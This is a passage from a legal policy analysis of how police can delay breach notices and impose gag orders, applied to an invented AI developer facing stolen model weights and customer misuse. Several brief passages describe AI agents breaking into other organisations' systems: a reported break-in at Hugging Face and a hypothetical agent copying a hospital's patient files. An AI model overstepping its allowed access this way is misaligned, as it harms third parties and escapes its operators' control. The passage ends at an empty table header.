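The determination explains at most 33 of the 67 days before F5 told the public, because F5 had already known about the intruder for 34 days when the Department acted. Finding the incident material before 8 September and not filing on time would have broken the rule, so F5 presumably went at least 30 days without reaching that decision. F5 did not publish the date of its decision, and a month could be reasonable if it learned about the source code only late in its investigation. Still, the open-ended time for deciding materiality let F5 stay silent for almost as long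 as the Attorney General's delay did, and no official had to approve it.

One period of delay is enough to account for the rest of the time before F5 filed. Thirty days from 12 September ended on Sunday, 12 October, and F5 filed three days later. If its original deadline was a few days after 12 September, the 30-day limit also fell later, and F5 filed earlier relative to it.

F5 gave no reason for the delay, and the Department has not published one. On 15 October, F5 released fixes for dozens of flaws and urged customers to install them. CISA ordered federal agencies to secure their F5 equipment the same day. The delay may have given F5 time to finish the fixes and the government time to prepare its order, so that customers could act as soon as they heard the news.

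This explanation fits the purpose of the Department's list better than its wording. The ground for unpatched flaws concerns the technique the intruder used to get in, while F5's problem was the theft of information about other flaws. The Department may have relied on the government's own repairs or on intelligence about the intruder. F5 also wrote that it knew of no undisclosed critical flaws and no attacks using the undisclosed flaws, so the danger looks less urgent than the delay implies.

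Customers had no public warning during the 67 days. F5 posted its account on its customer support site the day it filed, while it was still reviewing the files that described customers' equipment. It promised to contact those customers "as appropriate", so some of the people most directly exposed had to wait longer for details. The determination didn't forbid F5 from warning customers privately, but F5 has so many customers that warning them all would have been close to a public announcement.

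A delay wouldn't help an AI developer's customers in quite the same way. F5 could use the time to write fixes that made the stolen information less useful, but no update can stop a stolen copy of a model's weights from working. Alder could use a delay to block the thief's way in, replace the hospital's stolen passwords or help the FBI reach the thief. Once it had done those things, further delay would mainly benefit Alder.

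F5 also still had to meet its other reporting duties during the delay. The filing reported that a director had resigned from the board on 9 October to become an F5 executive, and the separate four-day deadline for reporting that change was about to expire. F5 reported both events together, but a company with a longer delay would have to announce such a change without mentioning the theft.

### What investors can still sue over

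A delay determination excuses a late filing but does not protect a company that makes misleading statements during the delay. If Alder's chief executive told investors in April that the company had never lost a model, the Attorney General's letter to the SEC would be no defence.

Staff who know about the theft also shouldn't trade on it. In 2018 guidance that it referred to when adopting the rule, the SEC told companies to consider restricting insiders' trades between an incident and its disclosure. If disclosure is delayed under Item 1.05(c), that restriction could last four months.

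When the SEC adopted Item 1.05, it also protected companies from liability under its main anti-fraud rule if all they did wrong was fail to file under the item. Investors claiming fraud must therefore point to a misleading statement, as the suit against F5 does. An F5 investor sued the company and four executives in federal court in Seattle (Smith, 2025, *Class Action Complaint*). He alleges that they misled investors about the strength of F5's security before F5 disclosed the breach and its share price fell, according to KIRO 7's *Lawsuit claims Seattle-based F5 overstated cybersecurity strength before revealing major breach*.

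The suit covers people who bought shares between 28 October 2024 and 27 October 2025. F5 learned of the intruder more than nine months after that period began, so the delay can't have caused most of the alleged harm. People who bought between 12 September and 15 October 2025 have the clearest complaint about timing, since the Department and F5 both knew of the breach at the time. They would still need to show that F5 misled them, and the determination gives the company a good defence against any claim that it should have filed sooner.

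The period ends on the day F5 published its annual results, not the day it disclosed the breach. Kahn Swick & Foti's *F5, Inc* (2025) recounts that F5 forecast weak growth for the following year, partly because of the breach. The firm represents investors in such cases, so its summary is one side's view, but the gap between the two dates illustrates a weakness in early filings. On 15 October, F5 could report only that it was still working out the financial effect. Twelve days later, investors learned what the breach might cost, though no official had asked F5 to withhold that information.

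The case was filed on 19 December 2025, and investors had until 17 February 2026 to ask to lead it, according to the *Case Summary* by DiCello Levitt, another firm that represents investors. Public summaries report no ruling on whether F5 misled anyone, so no court is known to have decided how much a delay determination protects a company from shareholder lawsuits.

AT&T's shareholders had less reason to complain, because the company said it did not expect the breach to have a material effect on its finances. Its customers sued over the loss of their data, and in 2025 AT&T agreed to pay $177 million to settle claims about this breach and an earlier one.

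## Delay clauses in health, finance, telecoms and state breach laws

American laws on stolen personal data have let police delay notices since California's took effect in 2003. Under most of these laws an ordinary investigator can start a delay, sometimes with a phone call, whereas only the Attorney General can approve one under the securities rule. The laws differ on whether the request must be in writing, when the delay ends, and whether a regulator is told of the breach in the meantime.

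None of these delay clauses covers a theft of model weights alone, because the notices they postpone concern people's data. They could apply if the intruder also took passwords or customer records. A legislature that wanted a delay clause for AI incidents could copy one of them.

| | Health rule | FTC Safeguards Rule | Telecoms rule, 2007 text | California breach law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What police can delay | Notice to patients, the media, the regulator and a contractor's client | Publication of the company's report | Notice to customers and the public | Notice to the people affected |
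| Form | Written or spoken | Written | Written | No set form |
| First period | As long as a written statement specifies; 30 days if spoken | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No set length |
| Longer delay | Needs a written statement | Up to 60 more days on written request, then only if FTC staff agree | As long as the agency thinks reasonably necessary | Continues until police decide notice is safe |
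| Does a regulator know meanwhile? | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily, though the FBI and Secret Service do | Not necessarily |

### The health rule and the 30-day phone call

Under federal health privacy rules, hospitals, insurers and their contractors that handle patient data must report breaches of it. Patients must be notified without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after the breach is discovered. Government commentary in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, a law firm's annotated copy of the rules, explains that the 60 days start when the incident is first known, however long the investigation takes.

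Under section 164.412, *Law enforcement delay*, of the Code of Federal Regulations, an organisation must delay a breach notice if a law enforcement official states that it would impede a criminal investigation or damage national security, whereas a company under the securities rule is free to disclose anyway. If the official's statement is in writing and specifies a period, the delay lasts for that period. If the statement is oral, the organisation must document it and the official's identity, and the delay lapses after 30 days unless the official sends a written statement within that time.

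That limit protects patients if an investigator forgets about the delay, because the duty to notify returns unless he acts. The rule is much looser for written requests. It sets no maximum for the period an official can specify, and he doesn't have to justify the request or persuade anyone else. It also doesn't cover a letter that asks a hospital to wait "until further notice" without specifying a time. A careful hospital would write back and ask for an end date.

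An official can also delay notice to the regulator. According to Bricker Graydon's commentary, the delay covers notice to patients, the media and the Department of Health and Human Services, as well as notice from a contractor to the organisation it works for. European data protection guidelines allow a delay only in notifying the people affected.

Suppose Alder AI, the invented developer, keeps patient records for the hospital that uses its model, and the intruder who copied Alder's weights also copied some of those records. Alder discovers this on 1 March 2027, so under the health rule it must tell the hospital by 30 April at the latest. An FBI agent phones on 3 March and says that any notice would impede his investigation. His call can delay the notice until 2 April, which is still within the 60-day limit, so it only excuses Alder from notifying the hospital before then. To delay the notice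 past 30 April, he would have to send a letter with an end date.

The agent might do better to let Alder warn the hospital. The hospital can't replace stolen passwords that it thinks are safe, and Alder's contract requires a warning within five days. The health rule postpones only the notices that the health rules require, not those required by contract. But a single warning would serve as both, so Alder could face conflicting duties. The agent can avoid this by stating that the letters to patients must wait and that Alder may warn the hospital in confidence.

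The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a similar rule for companies outside the hospital system that hold people's health records. It could apply to a developer whose chatbot stores medical files users have uploaded. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company has the burden of proving that any delay was necessary. A developer that relied on a phone call and kept no note of it would struggle to prove this.

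### The FTC hears first

The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses other than banks, such as mortgage lenders and car dealers that arrange loans. When someone acquires the unencrypted information of at least 500 customers without authorisation, the business must tell the FTC as soon as possible and within 30 days of discovery. The FTC planned to publish these reports in a database, and a police request postpones only that publication.

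In comments on the draft rule, the US Chamber of Commerce and several trade associations asked the FTC to let companies delay or withhold the report itself when police requested it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, suggested delaying publication instead. The FTC agreed with the center. In *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023), which contains the final rule and the reasons for it, the agency found "no reason to delay notice to the Commission itself" when the concern was public disclosure.

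To get a delay, the company ticks a box headed "Delayed Publishing" on the FTC's online form. It must state in its report whether an official has determined in writing that publicity would impede a criminal investigation or damage national security, and must give the FTC a way to contact the official. The FTC can therefore call the official to confirm the request, which the health department cannot do if it hasn't heard about the breach.

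The first delay lasts up to 30 days from the day the company reports. The official can ask in writing for up to 60 more. Any further delay requires FTC staff to determine that publicity still impedes the investigation or damages national security. If a lender takes the full 30 days to report, the breach can stay out of the database until 120 days after discovery before FTC staff have to make a decision. They aren't running the investigation and will mostly depend on what the official tells them, but having to convince someone at another agency should discourage the official from asking out of habit.

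A delay at the FTC may do little on its own to keep an incident secret. The FTC chose not to require letters to consumers because every state already had some form of consumer notice law. An investigator who persuades the FTC to wait must therefore also get a delay under the law of each state where the lender has affected customers, or the letters sent under those laws will reveal the incident.

The Safeguards Rule also specifies whose knowledge starts the reporting clock, which OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face left unclear. The clock starts on the first day that any employee, officer or other agent of the company knows of the breach, not counting the person who committed it. Two financial trade groups wanted it to start later, when the company "determines" that a reportable event has happened. The FTC refused, partly because it expected companies to be able to determine this quickly.

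Under a rule like this, an engineer who realised that a model had broken into another company would start the clock even if no executive knew about it. Staff who had seen only puzzling network traffic might not yet "know" of an incident. "Agent" here means a person acting for the company, so an AI agent's log of its own break-in probably wouldn't count until somebody read it. The exception for the culprit matters in insider thefts, because an employee who copies the weights knows about the theft from the start.

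Reporting to the regulator during an investigation costs the company little. FTC staff expected about 115 reports a year, each taking five hours and costing roughly $330 in labour.

### Telecoms and the agency's paper trail

By default, phone companies must wait before telling customers about a breach. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote its breach rule in 2007, when people were obtaining others' phone records by impersonating them. The FCC's *Notification of customer proprietary network information security breaches* (2020), an edition of that rule, requires a carrier to notify the Secret Service and the FBI within seven business days of determining that a breach has happened. Until the carrier has finished notifying both agencies, it may not tell its customers or the public, even if a state law requires it to. It must then normally wait another seven business days, which gives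 investigators time to decide whether they want a longer delay.

If an agency decides that notice would impede or compromise an investigation or national security, it can direct the carrier to wait for up to 30 days, and can extend that period for as long as it thinks reasonably necessary. When notice no longer seems likely to do harm, the agency must tell the carrier. The agency must put the original direction, any extension and this update in writing, and each document is logged at the time on the same system that holds the carrier's breach report. A parallel rule for services that help people with hearing or speech disabilities make calls, *47 C.F.R. § 64.5111*, uses the same procedure.

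The log makes it hard for a carrier to invent a request afterwards, because the agency wrote the documents and the log lists their dates alongside the date of the breach report. Under the health rule, by contrast, the only record of a phone call may be a note by the organisation that benefits from the delay. The agency's duty to tell the carrier when the delay can end is also useful, because without one a company may not know when it has to act. California's law requires a company to send its notices once police decide it is safe, but doesn't require police to tell the company that they have decided.

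The telecoms rule is weaker on duration because no one outside the agency has to approve an extension and there is no final deadline. The agency may also have its own interests at stake, as the FBI may have had in the AT&T breach, which fell under this rule. No public record shows whether the FBI or any other agency directed AT&T to delay notifying its customers. If one did, the log should contain the dates.

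The FCC's *Data Breach Reporting Requirements* (2024), which the commission voted for in December 2023, abolishes the compulsory wait before carriers notify customers. It requires carriers to tell customers within 30 days of determining that a breach has happened, unless law enforcement asks for a delay. Carriers would have to notify the FCC as well as the Secret Service and the FBI. The order also extends the rule from phone records to other personal data, such as Social Security numbers, and removes the requirement to notify customers where the carrier can reasonably conclude that harm is unlikely.

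In February 2024 the FCC indefinitely postponed these changes to section 64.2011, but not the rest of the order. It promised to announce a start date, and the 2007 text governs carriers until it does. The changes may be undone before then. Industry groups sued, arguing that the new rules were too similar to those Congress had struck down in 2017. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in August 2025, and the groups asked all sixteen of its judges to rehear the case. In October 2025 the court put that request on hold while the FCC, whose current chairman had voted against the rules, considered whether to reverse them.

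By June 2026 the FCC still hadn't decided and the court reopened the case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Data Breach Rules Still Under Review, Agency Says* (2026). In July the FCC told the judges that they didn't need to rehear it, even though the agency might still repeal the rules. The dispute is about how much data the rules cover and whether an agency can revive part of a package that Congress rejected. The delay for law enforcement isn't in dispute, but it could disappear with the rest of the amendments, leaving carriers with the 2007 version.

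### California's open-ended delay

California's breach law, section 1798.82 of its Civil Code, has the fewest procedural requirements of the four. Since January 2026, companies have had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify residents whose personal information an intruder has acquired. They can take longer if a law enforcement agency determines that notice will impede a criminal investigation. They must notify people promptly once the agency determines that notice won't compromise the investigation.

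The statute doesn't require a letter, a named officer or an end date, and no official has to review the request after a month. If the detective who made the request moves to another unit and nobody takes over the file, the company may wait indefinitely without clearly breaking the law. The state attorney general may not know about the delay, because when a breach affects more than 500 residents, the company sends the attorney general a sample of its notification letter only after it has written to the residents.

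Other states have tighter clauses. Florida's requires a written request for a specified period, like the dated letter in the health rule, and police can shorten or extend that period with another written request. The delay applies only to notices to individuals. A company whose breach affects at least 500 people in Florida must still report to the state's Department of Legal Affairs on time, just as the FTC must still be told under its own rule.

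A 2017 New York case shows how a company can misuse an investigation to excuse late notice. In October 2015, an intruder downloaded data on more than 220,000 patients from CoPilot Provider Support Services, a company that handled reimbursement for medicines. CoPilot began notifying the patients in January 2017 and blamed the delay on an FBI investigation. The investigation was real, but the state attorney general found that the FBI had never determined that notice would compromise it or told CoPilot to wait. The company paid $130,000, less than 60 cents per patient.

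CoPilot's excuse failed because the FBI's account contradicted it. If an investigator had casually said "we'd rather you kept this quiet", the investigator and the company might have remembered the conversation differently, and the attorney general would have had a much harder case. If the law had required a dated letter from law enforcement to justify the delay, the question would have been easy to settle by checking whether CoPilot had one.

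The penalty seems too small to deter a large company. Federal officials were harsher the same year with Presence Health, a hospital network that paid $475,000 for notifying patients, the media and the health department more than a month late that records on 836 people were missing. It had no police request to rely on. These two settlements show that regulators punish late notice, but they give little indication of how often police ask for delay or how long they need. Nobody can count the requests in California, because the law doesn't require anyone to file them.

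### A common federal clause

An FBI agent who wants to delay disclosure of a single breach may have to satisfy several of these laws at once. The agent might write a dated letter for a hospital, give a lender a determination to pass on to the FTC, direct a phone company through its reporting system to wait, and persuade the Attorney General to write to the SEC.

The Department of Homeland Security proposed a common standard in September 2023. Its report to Congress found 45 federal reporting requirements in force across 22 agencies, with deadlines ranging from one hour to 60 days, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). The report's eight recommendations included model wording for a delay clause. Under that wording, a company could delay disclosure if the Attorney General or an appropriate law enforcement official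 told it that disclosure posed a significant risk. The official could extend the delay by up to 30 days at a time, on written request.

According to the report, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *DHS Publishes New Recommendations on Cyber Incident Reporting*, the Department would have allowed delay when disclosure put a current police investigation at risk. It would also have allowed delay for dangers to public safety, national security or critical infrastructure. These grounds are much broader than those in the securities rule, which doesn't allow delay for an investigation alone. The proposal would make delay easier to get but require investigators to renew it more often. Wiley Rein's summary mentions no limit on the number of renewals, so the total delay could still be long.

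The recommendation concerned notices to the public and the people affected. The Department separately proposed that companies normally report to the government within 72 hours. Like the FTC's rule, this would let companies delay publicity for an investigation while still informing the government.

Agencies did not have to use the model wording. The FTC published its own clause less than two months later. It allowed a 60-day extension, while the Department had suggested 30 days. Wiley Rein thought the report might have come too late to affect the rule the SEC had adopted that July.

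Congress had ordered the report in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The same Act required CISA to write a reporting rule for critical infrastructure. Companies would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The Act doesn't let police postpone these reports. They go to CISA and are exempt from public records requests, so investigators have less reason to ask for a delay.

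CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed its September 2026 target for the final version, and sent that version to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect early in 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

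Some overlap with other laws should disappear, because a company that reports to another federal agency won't have to report again to CISA if the two agencies have an information-sharing agreement. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). But sharing reports among agencies doesn't give police a common way to delay notices to customers. Congress or each agency would still have to adopt a clause like the one the Department proposed to create one.

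### When only the weights are gone

CIRCIA is the only law in this group likely to cover a theft of model weights that involves no personal data. The proposed rule covers 16 sectors, including information technology, and generally exempts small businesses, but the largest AI developers are too big for that exemption. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). An incident can qualify if it causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, whatever kind of information was exposed, and the theft of a leading model's weights should meet that standard.

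If the final rule keeps this scope, Alder would have 72 hours to tell CISA about the theft. That would fill much of the gap in the state frontier AI laws, which usually require no report of a theft until someone is hurt. The White House could still narrow the rule during its review. Until the rule takes effect, a developer can report to CISA voluntarily. Since 9 November, the voluntary form has included a question about whether an insider was involved.

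The other four laws depend on what data the thief took. The health rule covers identifiable patient information, the Safeguards Rule covers the customer records of financial businesses, and the telecoms rule covers data about phone companies' customers. California's law covers particular combinations of data, such as a name with a social security number, or an email address with its password. Model weights don't fit any of these descriptions, except perhaps those of a model that can reproduce patient files from its training data.

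If an intruder takes only ordinary weights, these four laws don't require Alder to notify anyone, so it can agree to the FBI's request without breaking them. It would still owe any reports required by the securities rule, its contracts or the final CIRCIA rule. If the intruder also takes the email addresses and passwords of hospital staff in California, Alder may have to notify them, and a determination by the FBI could then delay those letters. In either case, Alder should immediately make everyone choose a new password. It can do this without explaining why, which protects the staff and reveals relatively little to the thief.

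When an AI agent breaks into somebody else's system, its developer may not be able to use a delay clause. If Alder's agent copied patient files from a hospital that wasn't an Alder customer, the hospital would have to notify the patients. Section 164.412 delays that notice only if an official makes the statement to the hospital or its contractor, so the FBI could not postpone it by speaking only to Alder.

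## Binding orders of silence and requests to keep an account open

Most delay clauses permit a company to wait but don't require it to, so an investigator who wants to be sure of its silence needs an order. Investigators can often get one when the suspect is a customer misusing a developer's model, because the laws that let them demand the customer's prompts and account records also provide for orders forbidding the developer to mention the demand. Such an order normally doesn't cover the misuse itself, so the developer can still report the misuse on time.

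Police may also ask the developer to keep the customer's account open so that they can watch him. American banks have handled similar requests for years, under written guidance that AI developers could copy. But a bank that keeps an account open mostly lets a suspect move money, whereas a developer would be supplying the tool he uses to do harm.

### Court orders about user data

The Stored Communications Act governs how American investigators get user data from companies that carry, store or process it for the public. The Act probably covers a chatbot company that keeps its customers' conversations. *In re Sealed Case* (Garcia, 2025), from the federal appeals court in Washington, explains that demands under the Act are presumptively public, so the company may normally tell the user about them.

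Under 18 U.S.C. § 2705(b), a government body can ask a court to order a company not to tell anyone that a warrant, subpoena or court order exists. The court must issue the order if it finds reason to believe that disclosure will endanger a person's safety or lead to flight, destroyed evidence, intimidated witnesses or other serious harm to an investigation or trial.

The order lasts as long as the court considers appropriate. The statute sets no maximum, though a 2017 Department of Justice policy advises prosecutors to ask for no more than a year. A company can ask the court to cancel or change the order. The government has argued that companies can bring only constitutional challenges. Garcia doubted this, because nobody could then ask a court to check whether an order complied with the Act, but left the question open.

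Challenging a nondisclosure order doesn't give a company more time to hand over the data. In January 2023, prosecutors served Twitter with a warrant for Donald Trump's account and an order not to disclose the warrant for 180 days. Twitter refused to produce anything until a judge had ruled on the order. The judge held the company in contempt and set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling each day after. Twitter finished producing the data 51 hours late, which counted as three days, so the fine came to $350,000. Pan (2023) upheld both the fine and the order in an earlier *In re Sealed Case*.

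Prosecutors can't make the finding of harm themselves. In December 2023, they persuaded a magistrate judge to issue a single nondisclosure order that they could attach to any subpoena for user records in one investigation over the next year, as long as they decided each time that disclosure would be harmful. X Corp., formerly Twitter, received one of these subpoenas and objected. Garcia held that the magistrate judge had to find reason to believe that disclosing each subpoena covered by the order would cause harm, and that she had not done so.

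The court noted that within a year the public may learn of the investigation, or the suspect may be arrested or die, and secrecy would then protect nothing. The same reasoning applies to any long delay that an official approves only at the start. The court doubted that any judge could justify an advance order this broad, though it didn't rule out narrower ones. Such orders would be useful to prosecutors investigating a hacking group with dozens of accounts at several AI developers.

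### National security letters

A national security letter is a demand for records that the FBI issues without going to a judge. In a letter to a communications company, the FBI can demand basic subscriber and billing records, but not the content of messages. Section 2709, which authorises these letters, applies to communications services and doesn't mention computer storage or processing, so it is less clear that a chatbot company would have to comply.

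| | Court order under section 2705(b) | National security letter under section 2709(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposes silence | A judge, at the government's request | A senior FBI official |
| What the company can't reveal | That the warrant, subpoena or court order exists | That the FBI sought or obtained the records |
| Risk of harm | Reason to believe that disclosure will cause it | Certification that disclosure may cause it |
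| Duration | Set by the court | No fixed end, but the FBI reviews it |
| How the company gets a review | It asks the court to cancel or change the order | It notifies the government, which must go to court, or it goes to court itself |

Under 18 U.S.C. § 2709(c), the FBI can bar a company from disclosing that it received a national security letter if an FBI official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The official must be the FBI's director or a designee ranking no lower than a deputy assistant director at headquarters or the special agent in charge of a field office. The company can still tell its lawyer and the staff it needs to answer the letter.

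A company that wants a court to review a requirement to stay silent can notify the government under section 3511 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, and the government then has 30 days to apply for a court order. This is easier for a small developer than hiring lawyers to sue the FBI, but the company still has to object before a judge will review the requirement.

If the company never objects, it depends on the FBI to lift the restriction. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required the Attorney General to adopt procedures for this. Under the procedures, the FBI reviews the need for secrecy three years after it opened the full investigation and again when it closes the case. The restriction ends unless the FBI finds that one of the statutory reasons still applies. If an investigation lasts ten years, the FBI might not review the secrecy of a letter sent in the fourth year until the case closes.

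The same Act lets recipients publish how extensively they have had to comply with these letters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*. A developer could therefore report a rough count without identifying any particular letter.

### Why courts have upheld these orders

American courts usually apply their strictest test, strict scrutiny, to rules that forbid speech in advance or single out a topic, and an order of silence arguably does both. Under this test, the government must show that it has a compelling reason to restrict the speech and that no milder restriction would work almost as well.

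The federal appeals court in New York wasn't sure that national security letters called for the strictest version of this test. Newman (2008), in *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey*, reasoned that the companies receiving them were not in the business of speaking, as film exhibitors and pamphleteers are, and that the letters restricted a narrow category of information. The court still found the procedure defective, so it required the government to start court review when a company objected and barred judges from treating an official's certification as conclusive. Section 3511 now provides for review started by the government. In 2017 the appeals court in San Francisco applied strict scrutiny to the revised law and upheld it.

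A Philadelphia appeals court applied strict scrutiny to an order under section 2705(b) in 2020, and Pan assumed in the Twitter case that the same standard applied. Both courts upheld the orders. In the Twitter case, the court found that protecting the secrecy of a criminal investigation was a compelling reason for the order. It found the order narrow enough because it lasted 180 days and covered only what Twitter had learned through the government's demand. Twitter could still talk about the investigation of the January 6 riot and criticise nondisclosure orders in general.

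Twitter had suggested telling one of Trump's representatives instead. The court rejected this because it would have had to judge whether the person Twitter picked could keep a secret. A developer would probably get the same answer if it asked to tell one trusted executive at a customer's firm about a warrant.

### The incident and the demand

On Monday, 5 April 2027, Alder AI, the invented developer, discovers that a customer is using its model to break into other companies' networks. On Wednesday the FBI serves a warrant for the customer's conversations, with a 180-day order of silence that runs until 4 October. Alder can't tell the customer or anyone else about the warrant. But it knew about the break-ins before the warrant arrived, so it can warn the companies he attacked, publicly describe his methods and file any report it owes a state office.

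The wording of both statutes supports this, because it restricts disclosure of the government's demand and doesn't mention the conduct under investigation. The constitutional reasoning also supports it. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished what a grand jury witness already knew from what he learned by being made a witness, and Pan relied on that distinction. An order that stopped Alder from reporting its own discovery would be much harder to defend than the one Twitter received.

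Alder's position is harder if it first learns of the misuse from the warrant. It can search its own logs and report what it finds, but its sudden interest in one customer might reveal that the FBI had asked about him. Alder would do better to ask the prosecutor to seek a change to the order that expressly allows a confidential report. Courts can make such changes quickly. In June 2023, prosecutors asked a judge to let Twitter tell Trump about the warrant because so much had become public, and the judge agreed the same day. The revised order kept only the case agent's name secret.

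A developer that wrongly assumes the order covers the incident will report late, and until the order ends or a court changes it, the developer can't tell the regulator that it waited because of the warrant. California, New York and Illinois don't require incident reports to disclose warrants, so Alder can file a truthful report that leaves the warrant out.

These orders are of little use when an outsider breaks in and copies a model's weights. Section 2705(b) applies when the government demands user data under the Stored Communications Act. If the FBI wants Alder's own network logs, Alder can hand them over voluntarily or wait for a grand jury subpoena. The federal rules on grand jury secrecy don't bind witnesses, so an investigator who wants Alder to stay silent about the theft will usually have to ask.

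### Reform bills

Congress may soon make court orders of silence harder to get. The House passed the NDO Fairness Act on 31 August 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Scott Fitzgerald's *Rep. Fitzgerald's NDO Fairness Act Passes House of Representatives* (2026). It had passed the bill twice before, according to *RGS Applauds Third Passage of the NDO Fairness Act* (2026), a statement from the technology industry coalition Reform Government Surveillance. Senators Chris Coons and Mike Lee had introduced the Senate version, *NDO Fairness Act of 2026* (2026), in January. The House bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 14 September.

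The bill would require judges to make written findings based on specific facts and confirm that each order was narrowly tailored, according to *H.R. 6048* from the bill tracker The Lobby News. The two lines of reasons that the magistrate judge gave in the X case would presumably no longer be enough. Microsoft, which receives such orders and has an interest in limiting them, supports the bill in *House passes historic reforms to rein in secret surveillance*.

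Better findings don't help the public much if they stay sealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* argues that after the X decision, courts may demand a stronger process, but outsiders may never learn whether anyone followed it. A separate bill, the Government Surveillance Transparency Act, would address this by requiring police to notify the targets of electronic surveillance and creating a process to unseal applications once secrecy no longer protects an investigation. Senators and representatives from both parties reintroduced it in February 2026, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers, privacy advocates push for reform of government surveillance rules*.

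The NDO Fairness Act amends section 2705, so it wouldn't affect the rules for national security letters or a developer's duty to report misuse.

### How banks handle a request to keep an account open

A bank that finds suspicious activity will often want to close the account. Police may prefer that the account stay open, because the customer might otherwise move his money to an offshore bank that they can't monitor, as Civic Research Institute's *Money Laundering, Terrorism and Financial Institutions* (2007) explains. In June 2007, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which oversees suspicious transaction reporting for the Treasury Department, issued guidance on requests to keep such accounts open.

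FinCEN's *Requests by Law Enforcement for Financial Institutions to Maintain Accounts* (2007) advises a bank to ask for a written request if law enforcement wants it to keep an account open. The request should come from a supervisor at the agency or a prosecutor, and should state its purpose and duration, which can be up to six months. The agency can send another request when the first one expires. FinCEN recommends keeping the documents for at least five years after the request expires, although the law on bank records doesn't require it.

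The bank uses its own standards to make the final decision on whether to keep the account open. If it does, it must still file suspicious activity reports on the account. The customer isn't told about those reports, so they keep the government informed without alerting the suspect. A bank that learns of an investigation from a subpoena or a similar demand should contact law enforcement before deciding whether to close the account.

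Bankers have sometimes refused these requests, despite assurances that nobody would penalise them for what the customer did next. Congress gave them firmer protection in January 2021. Under section 5333 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, a bank that follows a written request isn't liable under the money-laundering rules for keeping the account open, and regulators can't punish it solely for doing so. The protection ends on the termination date, which every request must now include. The statute doesn't repeat the six-month limit, and it leaves what else a request must contain to Treasury guidance.

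Under the statute, federal investigators must also notify FinCEN before they send a bank a request, and state or local police need FinCEN's agreement. Within two business days of sending the request, the requesting agency must give FinCEN a copy and say whether the bank has complied. Like the telecoms log, these records make it hard to invent a request afterwards.

### Leaving a misuser's access running

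Suppose the FBI asks Alder not to ban the customer who is breaking into networks. The bureau wants to know who he is and who pays him, and his conversations with the model may show both. If Alder bans him, he may switch to a model he can download and run on his own machine, where nobody can watch him. Police make the same argument about offshore banks, but it may be stronger here because prompts can reveal a man's plans, while a bank statement shows only his payments.

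The FBI would still need legal process to see most of the account's activity. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies from voluntarily disclosing the contents of users' communications, with exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the company. Investigators would need a warrant for stored conversations and probably a wiretap order to follow new ones as they happen. A request to keep access open will therefore often come with an order of silence.

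The banking analogy is limited because the harm from an open AI account can be harder to reverse. Keeping a bank account open can hurt people, for example if a fraudster uses it to collect from new victims, but police can trace the money, and a court can sometimes freeze or return it. When a model helps its user break into a hospital's network, the developer's own system carries out part of the attack, and nobody can recall the stolen records. Likewise, if a model gives a user instructions for making a poison, nobody can recall them.

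The damage can also happen in much less than the six months that FinCEN allows for a request to keep an account open, as it did at Hugging Face. Anthropic banned the accounts of GTG-1002, the group that used Claude for espionage, as it identified them. If it had left them all open for six months, the group could have attacked many more organisations.

A developer has some options that a bank lacks. Alder could leave the account open but make the model refuse anything useful for an attack, switch the customer to a weaker model, or cut off the tools that let an agent act on outside systems. Police would still see some of his activity, and he would get less help. He might notice the change, though, and a hacker who splits his work into innocent-looking requests could still get what he needs. This approach also depends on the developer recognising harmful requests, which it may have failed to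 do for weeks before it caught him.

Banning him may also harm the investigation less than closing a bank account would. Developers routinely ban customers who break their rules, so a ban with the usual notice doesn't reveal a warrant or even police interest. He may just think an automatic filter caught him.

If Alder sees him choose a new target and warns it, the target may lock him out and he may realise that somebody is reading his conversations. If Alder says nothing, it knowingly leaves the target exposed. A request to keep his access open will therefore often also be a request to delay warning his victims. FinCEN's guidance doesn't help with that, because it was written for accounts, not for notices to third parties.

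Alder also has no equivalent of the banks' safe harbour. Section 5333 protects only financial institutions, and only from liability under the money-laundering rules. A written request would show that Alder acted for the police, but it would also prove that Alder knew what its customer was doing. A company the customer attacked the following week could use the request to sue Alder.

The banking rules are a good model for the paperwork, since a developer could insist on a letter from a supervisor with a purpose and an end date, keep it, and continue reporting to the authorities in the meantime. But they are a poor guide to whether the developer should agree to keep the account open. Alder could reasonably do so if it can reliably block the harmful requests, or if the customer is only asking questions that any search engine would answer. If the customer is attacking real networks and Alder can't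 stop the model from helping, it should cut him off and preserve his records for the FBI.

Extending the banks' safe harbour to AI developers without that distinction would be risky, because fear of being sued gives a developer a reason to refuse an FBI request, and in the most dangerous cases refusing protects the next victim.

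## What the written record should contain and who should check it

If the FBI asks an AI developer to delay reporting a theft, no frontier AI law requires either of them to write the request down. Most older delay clauses require some paperwork, but often only the company and the police see it. A delay record is a written account of who asked for a delay, on what ground, for what period, and how it ended. A legislature could base the requirements for an AI delay record mostly on rules that already apply to phone companies, hospitals and banks.

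### What existing rules put in writing

An asterisk marks official guidance; everything else in the table is law. "Not set" means that the provision itself gives no period.

| | Who writes | What they write | Who receives it | Retention | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
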